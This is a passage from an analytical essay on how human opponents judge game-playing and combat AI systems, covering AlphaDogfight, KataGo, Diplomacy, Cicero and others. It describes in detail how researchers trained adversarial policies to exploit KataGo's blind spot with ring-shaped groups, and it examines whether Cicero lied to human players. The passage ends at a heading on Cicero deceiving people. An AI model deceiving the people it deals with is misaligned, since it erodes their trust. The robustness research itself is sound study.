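Banger began with the manoeuvres and safety rules the Air Force teaches. After four losses he told viewers that the "standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working". He said he was taking much of the damage in the first turn, so he would try to stay out of the area in front of the program's nose. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, confirms that the program had been winning with quick kills as the aircraft first met. In the fifth fight Banger broke sharply out of the plane of the turn and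 survived those first passes, but he lost after a long turning fight at 9 g.

This impression was useful because it was specific and Banger could act on it straight away. He had correctly identified why he was losing so quickly. But that wasn't his only problem, because avoiding the early shots didn't get him into a position to fire.

### What the AlphaDogfight simulator rewarded

Another explanation Banger gave after the event, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, was that the program didn't have to follow the training rules that had shaped his habits. One rule requires pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart. Heron's program sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. At that range, a pilot who destroys the other aircraft risks flying into the wreckage.

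The Navy commander explained that training rules also forbid head-on gun attacks, so most pilots aren't used to making them. The chance to fire lasts about three seconds, and the pilot has to aim while avoiding a collision. Aiming was easier in the simulator because its gun was "essentially a laser beam" (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*), whereas real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of the target. The simulator also offered only guns, so the trial couldn't show how the program would use missiles.

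The most common objection was that the program had perfect information. The simulator gave it Banger's exact range, altitude, speed and direction at every moment. The organisers designed Banger's headset display to show him matching information, including the enemy's distance and closing speed, but he still had to read it while flying.

Venable (2020), in *Are The Days Of Manned Fighters REALLY Numbered?*, used his own experience to show how much information about an opponent could matter. As an Air Force pilot in the early 1990s, he fought two other F-16s in training, and a radio problem let him hear his opponents telling each other what they were about to do. One aircraft normally loses to two, but he won all five engagements. He argued that Heron's program had received far better information than he had, and that no existing aircraft had sensors that could supply it.

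Venable's story shows that extra information can decide a fight, but it doesn't show how much of Heron's 5–0 win came from it. The organisers could have measured this by making the program's information less accurate and running the fights again. They acknowledge that perfect information was unrealistic.

The headset also had mixed effects. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the losing programs, pointed out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality. But Banger didn't have to endure turning at 9 g. The Navy commander once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then went home for a nap. In a real aircraft, the long fifth fight would have been much harder on Banger.

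Neither Venable nor the Navy commander had fought the program, so they were assessing the test, not describing an opponent they had faced. They agreed that the program had perfect information. Venable thought this explained the result, but the commander was impressed by the program's aim and efficient flying and said he was ready to have AI help in his cockpit.

### Heron's record against other programs

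Five wins against one pilot are a small sample, like the five against MaNa, but the 15 gun attacks to none make it very hard to believe the two sides were equal. Heron's fights against the other programs are a much larger sample. It won 93% of the decided fights, with 213 kills and 16 losses, which would put it about 450 Elo points above its average opponent.

The average hides large differences between the opponents. One of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day. Heron's program was clearly the best of the eight. It beat the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's, by 16 kills to 4 in the final, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points.

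But Heron's record against other programs doesn't resolve the objections to Banger's match, because those programs fought in the same simulator, with the same perfect information and the same gun. If Heron's success depended on these conditions, it could have beaten the other programs as easily and still done badly in a real aircraft. Fights against more human pilots would have helped show whether Banger was typical, which is a separate question. The organisers planned to move his simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try it, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale*.

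Javorsek was cautious about the result. "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," he told reporters. He thought even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16.

### AI in real aircraft

The next tests used the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that software could fly it. In September 2023, an AI flew it in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA confirmed the fights the following April. The X-62A carried pilots who could take control, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never needed to during 21 test flights. DARPA and the Air Force did not disclose who won.

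The safety pilots' decision not to intervene is in some ways better evidence than praise, because they were in the aircraft and would have been in danger if it had flown badly. But it is evidence only of safety. A safety pilot would have no reason to take over from a program that stayed within every limit, even if it lost every fight.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while the AI flew it against another F-16. He said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. Kendall was not the AI's opponent, and he could learn little about decisions to fire from one hour-long flight. He was also planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft, so he had already committed himself to the technology.

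In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI from the defence company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter on three flights with a pilot on board. On the third flight it faced a real Gripen D. The flights were exercises in combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and missiles. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The companies called the flights a success but gave no score, and even a win would have been weak evidence of skill in close-range dogfighting.

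Another project, Have Remy, used the X-62A in 2025 to test whether skills learned in simulation carry over to flight. According to Aerospace America, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin to train an AI to evade incoming missiles. They trained it in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, then flew it on the real aircraft. Lockheed Martin first released the results in February 2026. Evading missiles is a narrower skill than dogfighting, but the project addressed Javorsek's doubt about results from simulation alone.

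### Measuring trust

DARPA wanted a pilot to manage the wider battle while an AI handled the dogfight, and its main concern was whether pilots would trust the AI enough to work with it. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes Javorsek saying the trials' goal was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot". After the trials, ACE was to start measuring pilots' trust in AI on real aircraft.

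In 2021 ACE researchers observed how pilots behaved when an AI appeared to be flying their plane. Each pilot rode in the back of an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa, while a safety pilot in front carried out the AI's commands by hand. The pilot in the back had a separate battle-management task to do on a screen. The researchers recorded that pilot's physical responses and compared the time spent on the task with the time spent checking what the AI was doing, for example by looking out of the window.

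A pilot who says he trusts the AI but keeps looking up to check on it probably trusts it less than he says. How often he checks is an imperfect measure of trust, since he may also stop checking because the other task is too demanding. It also doesn't show whether the AI deserves that trust, because a pilot might feel calm with a program that has a serious fault he hasn't yet seen.

### Who released the testimony

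DARPA wanted AlphaDogfight to persuade pilots as well as test the AI, and Javorsek said he would consider it a success if it convinced just a couple of them. DeMay and colleagues write that DARPA and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the trials worked together to maximise publicity and presented them as an e-sports competition, with commentators and a promotional video. Heron had a commercial interest too, and within days of winning it told Janes that it wanted more work on the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft.

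DARPA, the sponsor, gave differing accounts of how ready the technology was. Its acting deputy director opened the competition by saying the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. During the broadcast of the final, DARPA officials said AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over control in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). The two claims are compatible if the first was only about design work, but a reader who saw just one of them would get a very different idea of how advanced the technology was.

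The American trials also differed in how much their builders and sponsors published:

| Trial | Human opponents | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| AML, 1973 | A Navy pilot and a NASA engineer | Figures for 29 fights, including seven losses |
| ALPHA, 2015–16 | Gene Lee; a group of 12 fighter pilots | Reports of wins, but no full score |
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Banger | The score, with all five fights broadcast live |
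| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Pilots of a crewed F-16 | The number of test flights, but not who won |

There may be good military reasons to keep the X-62A results secret, but outsiders can't check officials' claims that secret results are impressive. ALPHA's case is weaker because its developers publicised the wins without saying how many fights there were. Lee's praise might be sincere and still mislead if nobody quoted pilots who were less impressed.

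NASA's report is easier to trust because it includes the program's losses, its faults and the pilots' complaints. For AlphaDogfight, DARPA chose the pilot and the conditions, and the final report to the agency was marked "For Official Use Only". But Banger spoke between rounds on a live broadcast, so DARPA couldn't wait for the final score before deciding whether to publish his remarks.

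## Can an expert opponent tell where a machine is weak?

Banger worked out within five simulated dogfights why Heron's program was hitting him so early, but he never found a way to hit it back. Kasparov had done better in 1996, when he realised that Deep Blue played poorly when it had nothing concrete to calculate and chose his moves accordingly. Whether an opponent finds a weakness depends on how often it appears in normal play, how many games he gets and whether he can risk losing some while he looks.

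### Average strength and worst case

An Elo rating describes how a program does on average against the opponents it happens to meet. Exploitability depends on the single opponent who would do best against it. For a two-player game,

exploitability = best average score any opponent could achieve − score under perfect play by both sides

Nobody can calculate how often the best possible opponent would beat a Go program, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But if any opponent beats the program regularly, the best possible opponent would win at least as often.

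A player who is trying to win a short match is badly placed to find that opponent's strategy. Suppose a fault turns up by chance in a share f of normal games. The probability of meeting it at least once in n games is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault appears in one game in a thousand, a player has a 0.5% chance of meeting it in a five-game match and would need about 3,000 games for a 95% chance. An expert's real chance may be much lower, because some faults appear only after a series of moves that would lose against any competent opponent, and good players avoid such moves. A player who does meet the fault still has to notice that the machine has gone wrong and work out how to reproduce it.

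### Faults that players found: AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

MaNa found a weakness in AlphaStar during the live game of January 2019, when he played a new version with a restricted view. He flew a transport carrying a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar brought its army home to deal with them. He picked the units up and left, and when the army set out again, he came back and it turned round. Meanwhile he built a stronger army and won with it. By contrast, neither TLO's surprise at AlphaStar's strength nor MaNa's remark about its human style would have helped anyone beat it.

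This fault was easy to find because it appeared several times in one game, MaNa could see it, and he risked only a few units by testing it. The tactic also delayed the large battles in which AlphaStar's speed mattered most.

OpenAI Five's public games let thousands of people experiment with no penalty for losing, and a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly. If humans had the same 0.6% chance of winning every game, the probability of winning a given run of ten, as one team did, would be 0.006¹⁰, or about 6 in 10²³, so that team hadn't just been lucky. The program's 99.4% winning rate was a good guide to how a typical team would do, but it greatly overstated the program's chances against a team that knew what to try.

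### The attack on KataGo

Nobody is known to have found the most serious weakness in KataGo by playing it normally. KataGo is the open-source Go engine that analysts used to check AlphaGo's moves. David Wu published it in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs have practised with it since. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program specifically to beat it. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position they liked, but they didn't use the numbers inside it. The training worked like this:

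1. The attacking program started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it was learning to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. A Go program usually looks ahead by assuming that its opponent would choose moves as it does. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. A random player would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the attacker began against an early, weak version. Once it was winning often enough it moved on to later versions, and then to ones that searched further before each move.

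The first attacker won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computers. The attack worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo with its search turned off. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the training.

The second attacker found a real weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game. Often that estimate collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring, too late to save it.

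Wu has suggested that the network learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe. A rule that moves from each stone to its neighbours could go wrong when the stones form a ring. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's internal activity differed sharply in a few places late in its processing, so the problem seems connected to the ring itself.

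KataGo remained vulnerable even when it searched more. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

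A 97.3% score against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 Elo points above it. Yet Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice at Go, beat the attacker by 65.5 points with White and 36.5 with Black, according to the project's page *Human games*. The attacker was predicting his moves as if he were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that it would have won with better predictions. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. No single rating scale such as Elo can represent these results, because it would place any player stronger than KataGo above everyone KataGo beats.

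### An amateur learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, another co-author, is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about 6-dan amateur level, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. He studied the attacker's games, then used its method without computer help. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, which was based on KataGo. In the remaining game he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

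He also beat the same program after giving it nine handicap stones. A top professional with that advantage would win almost every game against anyone. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero, another strong program. Other people have since used the method against several Go programs.

Pelrine used knowledge that most professionals didn't have, and he needed ordinary Go skill to apply it. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, despite years of public use. Wu has said he had already noticed Go networks having trouble with ring-shaped groups. But knowing that a program misjudges an unusual position is very different from knowing how to reach that position in a game.

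The usual checks would also have failed to correct a professional who felt that KataGo was completely in control. KataGo's log would have shown it winning almost to the end. A panel of engines might have given the same evaluation, because Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several others were vulnerable to the same attack.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022 Wu's team began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a ring was already forming. The original attacker did steadily worse, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used a small amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved versions. It found a slightly different way to use the ring and won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

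In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For the first, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built on a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some people suspected that the mistake came from the convolutional network KataGo used at the time, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board.

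| Program | Protection | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Training that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
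| Experimental KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Experimental program | Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. The rows involve different attackers with different amounts of training, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean KataGo became easier to beat.

Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on, and new attacks generally needed more computing power, but no defence stopped a newly trained attacker. After nine rounds, the experimental KataGo still lost to new versions of the ring, although Tseng and colleagues say that people find the different versions about equally easy to defend against. The transformer program reached top human level by their estimate and won two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to a new attacker, so a convolutional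 network can't be the only cause of the weakness. They now suspect self-play training, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots.

They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attacker won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 version, though at only 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training* reports that Pelrine learned to use this method by hand as well.

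In August 2026, KataGo's training project released the first official transformer networks from its main training run, describing them as stronger and more efficient than the old networks. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them yet, but the earlier transformer's losses suggest that switching to transformers may not have fixed the problem.

### Were the programs really beyond professionals?

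*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program can't be superhuman if strong human players can beat it reliably. That is a reasonable use of the word, but professionals who thought Go programs were beyond them usually meant that they couldn't win by playing good Go. The attack gives them no reason to change their minds. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and KataGo is stronger.

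A series in July 2026 supports the professionals' view. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo with a two-stone handicap, starting with two stones already on the board. He lost the first game badly after an early move he hadn't expected. He won the second by four and a half points after 290 moves, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he won the third by eleven and a half points.

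The PC Gamer headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention Shin's handicap, which is important. He apparently won by playing normal Go, and the handicap suggests that the organisers didn't expect an even contest without it. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten a KataGo-based program after giving it nine stones. The two programs were different versions, but the contrast still illustrates well how little playing strength reveals about exploitability.

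The attack does refute the stronger belief that nobody could beat these programs. When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he called AI an entity that could not be defeated, which was probably already false for the public programs of the time. Outsiders never had the chance to attack AlphaGo itself, but Wang and colleagues describe a separate project that attacked a copy of its successor, AlphaZero, and won 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits. They estimate that the copy was at least as good as a top-200 professional at that setting.

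### Diplomacy experts who were asked to find weaknesses

In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked two experts to look for weaknesses in a Diplomacy program, whereas most of the experts so far were trying to win a match. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. They write down their orders and reveal them simultaneously. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they cooperate only through their moves.

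The experts were Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. In each game, one of them played against six copies of the same program. They faced three programs:

- DipNet, an earlier program that imitated human players;
- the "blueprint", an improved imitator;
- SearchBot, which used the blueprint but also searched for better moves on the current turn.

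The two men together played 35 games against each program, five with each of the seven powers. With each power, they finished their games against DipNet before moving on to the blueprint and then SearchBot.

A player's score is their squared number of supply centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squared numbers. If all seven are equally good, each should average one-seventh, or 14.3%. The paper gives no margins of error for the experts' scores, but we can calculate an upper limit. A score between 0 and 1 with an average of m can't have a standard deviation above √(m(1 − m)), so the standard error over 35 independent games is at most √(m(1 − m)/35).

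| Program | Experts' average score | Largest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | 8.2 points |
| Blueprint | 22.5% | 7.1 points |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | 3.9 points |

The experts' score against DipNet is at least three standard errors above par, so they almost certainly found a weakness they could exploit. The evidence that they found one in the blueprint is much weaker, and their advantage there may have been luck. They were probably losing to SearchBot. They had the most practice by the time they played it, so unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for their poor score, though they may have been tired.

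Gray and colleagues also trained programs to find weaknesses. One scored at least 54% against six copies of the blueprint, at the same setting the experts had faced, so the experts had found, at most, a small part of the blueprint's weaknesses. SearchBot was too slow to train against, so the researchers trained a program against a faster imitation of it, and that program scored at least 42%. SearchBot is almost certainly harder to exploit than the imitation. Even so, the experts' 5.7% shows only that two very good players couldn't find a weakness in 35 games.

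The experts' scores were still useful. They put the three programs in a clear order, and the trained attackers also did worse against the imitation of SearchBot than against the blueprint. SearchBot played well in 116 anonymous games on a popular website, averaging 26.6% and ranking 17th of 901 players. But unlike the expert test, those games couldn't show how it would do against an opponent who knew he was facing six copies of the same program and could study their behavior.

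### More than a thousand games of Generals.io

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested their program mainly through ordinary competition. In Generals.io, two players build up armies on a grid, see only the area around their own territory and try to capture each other's base. From April to June 2026, the program played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder, where an automatic system matches players, and won 82.5% of them. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings.

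The researchers didn't change the program during those two months, so regular opponents had time to study it. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67 (including a few later games), a lead of about 180 Elo points. Mithraaaa's 256 games against it were far more than anyone had against AlphaGo or Deep Blue. The program also beat the other top player, shimatetsu, by 32 to 18.

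Those games are good evidence of the program's average strength, and some evidence that it lacks faults a strong player would come across often. If a fault appeared by chance in one game in a hundred, Mithraaaa would have had a 92% chance of meeting it at least once, but only a 2.5% chance if it appeared in one game in 10,000. Even if he had met a fault once, he might not have learned how to cause it.

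Nobody had asked the ladder players to look for weaknesses, and a player who spends games on strange experiments loses rating points. The program also learned entirely by playing against its current self, which Tseng and colleagues suspect is the cause of KataGo's weakness. Straka and colleagues averaged the network's settings over a long stretch of training, partly hoping it would cope better with varied opponents, but nobody has yet trained an attacker to test whether that worked. Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a fast simulator, so other researchers could train a similar program and attack it.

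## Why do opponents see intention in a machine's moves?

To find a weakness in a program, an opponent has to predict what it will do next, and the easiest way is to treat it as having goals. MaNa could repeatedly lure AlphaStar's army home because he could count on it to defend its base. Players constantly talk about machines this way, and doing so often helps them win, but it is a much less reliable guide to what happens inside the machine.

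### From the action to the reason

People use the same reasoning on one another:

1. From experience, a player knows which reasons lead people to which actions.
2. He sees an action.
3. He infers the reason that would most probably have produced it.

An action's strength as evidence of an aim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the action is with that aim than without it. Suppose a chess player thinks that an opponent who wants to damage his pawn structure would make a certain sacrifice half the time, and that any other opponent would make it one time in 50. The ratio is then 25. If he put the odds of that aim at 1 to 5 before the move, the sacrifice raises them to 5 to 1.

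Inferring intention from a move fails when a different process could produce the same move. If a program that can calculate how to win the pawn back would also make the sacrifice half the time, we can't tell from the sacrifice whether it came from intention or calculation. Kasparov misread Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice in 1996 because he hadn't considered that kind of calculation as a possible cause. The fighter pilot Gene Lee may have made a similar mistake when he said ALPHA seemed aware of his intentions, and so may Dong Kim when he said Libratus seemed to see his cards, because a human would probably need that knowledge to respond so well.

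### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". You treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will act accordingly (Dennett, quoted in Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues, 2020, *Re-imaging the intentional stance*). Dennett contrasted this with the design stance, which predicts a thing's behaviour from how its makers built it to work, and the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics.

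Any player can predict that a chess program will recapture when its queen is taken, even though nobody could predict the move from the physics of the program's chips, and working it out from the program's design would take millions of calculations. Such predictions succeed because good moves are scarce, so Deep Blue's search, AlphaGo's networks and a human grandmaster all arrive at many of the moves that a rational player would choose. A successful prediction is therefore weak evidence of which kind of process chose the move.

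Dennett argues that a system has intentions as long as we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having beliefs and goals. On this view, a player who says "it wants my rook" is making a legitimate claim about what the program will do, without claiming anything about its inner life. If players avoided such language, they often couldn't say anything useful about the program's play.

The player goes wrong when he relies on the rest of what he knows about people. Someone who gives up a pawn for a long-term advantage probably judges other long-term questions well, but Deep Blue could make the sacrifice and still fail to find a plan in quiet positions. The stance also assumes the system is rational, so it tends to fail where a program is weak. A player who assumed KataGo wanted to win and understood the rules would have expected it to save its ring of stones.

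### Random opponents that seemed to have minds

Some experiments test how much of the impression remains when the opponent has no real strategy. In *Imaging the Intentional Stance in a Competitive Game*, Gallagher, Jack and colleagues (2002) scanned volunteers' brains while they played stone, paper, scissors. The volunteers believed they were sometimes playing the experimenter and sometimes a computer, but during the scans both opponents' moves were random. When volunteers thought they faced a person, they showed more activity in one region near the front of the brain, which earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds.

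Chris Frith, who worked on that experiment, later wrote in *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) that all the volunteers felt a distinct difference between the two opponents. They described the "person" as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the "computer" as following a prior design. They felt more time pressure against the computer, so the difference wasn't simply that the person seemed harder to play.

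However, the researchers had told the volunteers that the computer followed simple rules, so they may have been responding to that rather than to its being a machine. To separate the two, Abu-Akel and colleagues told 24 students that they would face four opponents: a professional player, a person following a script, an intelligent program that analysed their strategy and a program following a script. Again, every move was random. Brain regions associated with thinking about minds were more active when the students believed they were playing the professional or the intelligent program than when they believed their opponent was following a script. Whether they believed the opponent was human affected fewer of these regions.

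Brain scans are indirect evidence. *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, a 2026 study using the same game, warns that other differences between the tasks it compared could explain some of the activity. But the volunteers' own descriptions in Frith and Singer's account support the same conclusion as the scans.

*Can Machines Think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008) varied the opponent's appearance. Twenty men met a laptop, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a robot with a child's face and a man. They then played 90 rounds against each one from inside a scanner. In every round both sides chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting was the only way to score more than the opponent, but if both defected neither scored anything. It therefore seemed worth guessing what the opponent would do, although all four opponents' choices were random.

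The more human the opponent looked, the more fun the men had and the more intelligence they attributed to it. They rated the robot with a face as more competitive than the laptop or the Lego arms, yet they defected about 60% of the time whichever opponent they thought they were facing. During the practice session, one man complained that his opponent "always knows what I am playing". Chance easily produces such moments. In 90 coin tosses, for example, there is about a 77% chance of at least one run of five heads.

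None of these volunteers was an expert, and the random moves contained no strategy for them to detect. A grandmaster's impression of a strong program contains far more information. But these results show that a belief about the opponent can be enough to make a player sense a mind, and professionals who play a famous AI system already have strong beliefs about it.

### What makes a program seem human

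When the moves aren't random, small details of movement can greatly affect how human a machine seems. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of short videos of a video-game character running to a target, one controlled by a person and the other by an AI. Each judge saw six pairs and had to pick the character in each that moved more like a human. The typical judge chose the person five times out of six when the comparison was with two older AI agents, but only three times when it was with a new one, which is no better than guessing.

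The researchers had penalised the new agent in training for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly, and had let it turn by smaller angles. Judges said human movement looked smoother and more goal-directed, and one mentioned "deliberate camera movements". But all three agents had learned to reach the same target and did so about equally fast, so the jerky ones were no less goal-directed.

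Experienced gamers did no better at this than other people. Milani and colleagues note that experience helped in earlier studies, and they expect it to matter in a complete game. Judging a battle plan takes some knowledge of battles, while everyone is familiar with how people walk. The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt surer about one of the older agents than the other, although the typical judge was equally accurate with both.

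Those judges only watched, but in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), 15 people played a small shooting game against three kinds of AI team. Nine chose the team directed by a language model as the most human-like. One said the agents felt more human when "they adapted their behavior to mine", and another thought they matched his or her own play.

Twice a second, the language model received a description of the current situation, including each agent's health and whether it could see an enemy. It then assigned each agent one of four fixed skills: go to the goal, fight, defend or retreat. The description contained no record of the player's habits, so the agents were adapting to the state of the game rather than to the person. The Libratus players made a similar mistake when they thought the program was studying each of them. The team directed by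 the language model also won more often against people than the other two teams did, which may have added to the impression. Even so, its average rating for human-likeness was 2.8 out of 5, slightly below neutral.

### Cicero and its 82 opponents

In the full version of Diplomacy, players negotiate by private message before each turn, so they have to judge what their opponents intend. Meta's program Cicero played this version against people in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it worked:

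1. A planning module used the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player would do, and chose Cicero's moves in response.
2. For each message, it also picked a move for the recipient that the recipient might plausibly make and that would suit Cicero.
3. A language model, trained on conversations from 40,408 human games, wrote a message to fit both sets of moves.
4. Filters rejected many messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or seemed likely to make it less successful.
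5. Cicero planned again every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan.

The researchers call the planned moves "intents". The word here means a list of moves, with no reasons attached.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Users are told that the website takes part in AI research, but nobody told these players that a particular opponent was a program. No message during a game indicated that anyone suspected Cicero was a program, though one player mentioned a suspicion in the chat after a game.

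That record is impressive, but players who suspect a program have a reason to keep quiet. Bakhtin and colleagues report that in earlier games without messages, several people tried to spot the program so that they could attack it, though they often failed. The league's five-minute turns also left little time to think about an odd message, and human players make mistakes too.

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games and told the players beforehand that a computer would take part. Two to four people played in each game, and Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good.

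The players guessed which opponents were Cicero during the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured their success with an F-score, which combines the share of Ciceros a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right. A perfect score is 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, and the researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, and a player who accused everybody would have scored about 0.8. People who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers, but they may just have learned how many seats it usually held.

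### Was Cicero honest?

The players in those 24 games also marked every incoming message they thought was a lie. To check promises, the researchers used software that extracted the moves mentioned in each message and compared them with the moves the sender made. To measure persuasion, they asked players to enter their planned moves before negotiating. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan.

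| Messages sent to human players | From Cicero | From other people |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient thought the message was a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Sender broke a promise about a move | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it seems to have broken about half as many promises per message. The second comparison is uncertain because software counted the broken promises, and only 51% of those it flagged in a test were real. The software also missed lies that didn't concern a specific move, such as false offers of an alliance.

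Still, the players' suspicions were poor evidence of lying, even when they judged one another. They marked 162 of one another's messages as lies, and senders admitted lying in 45 messages, but only five messages were in both groups. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three of the admitted lies.

They may have distrusted Cicero more because they knew a program was playing and because they were lying to it more themselves, in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. Cicero's mistakes probably also contributed. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes sent messages that contradicted its own plan. A person who sent such a message would usually be lying, but Cicero's language model could produce one by accident.

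Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, went further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He called Cicero's messages over the course of a game "garbage" and said they didn't reflect what it was doing. His claim is too strong for a single turn, since experts who checked messages in 126 situations found about 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, even before filtering. He has a better case over a whole game, because Cicero's reasoning about messages covered only the current turn and didn't model how they might affect a relationship later.

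May's team also found that messages barely helped Cicero when it played against copies of itself. In 180 games, three copies could communicate and four could not. The most useful kind of message gained only 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages, and the true gain could easily have been zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. These games don't show how a silent Cicero would have done against people, who might have refused to work with a player who never answered. But they suggest that opponents who attributed its success to clever negotiation were crediting the wrong part of the program.

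### The case that Cicero deceived people

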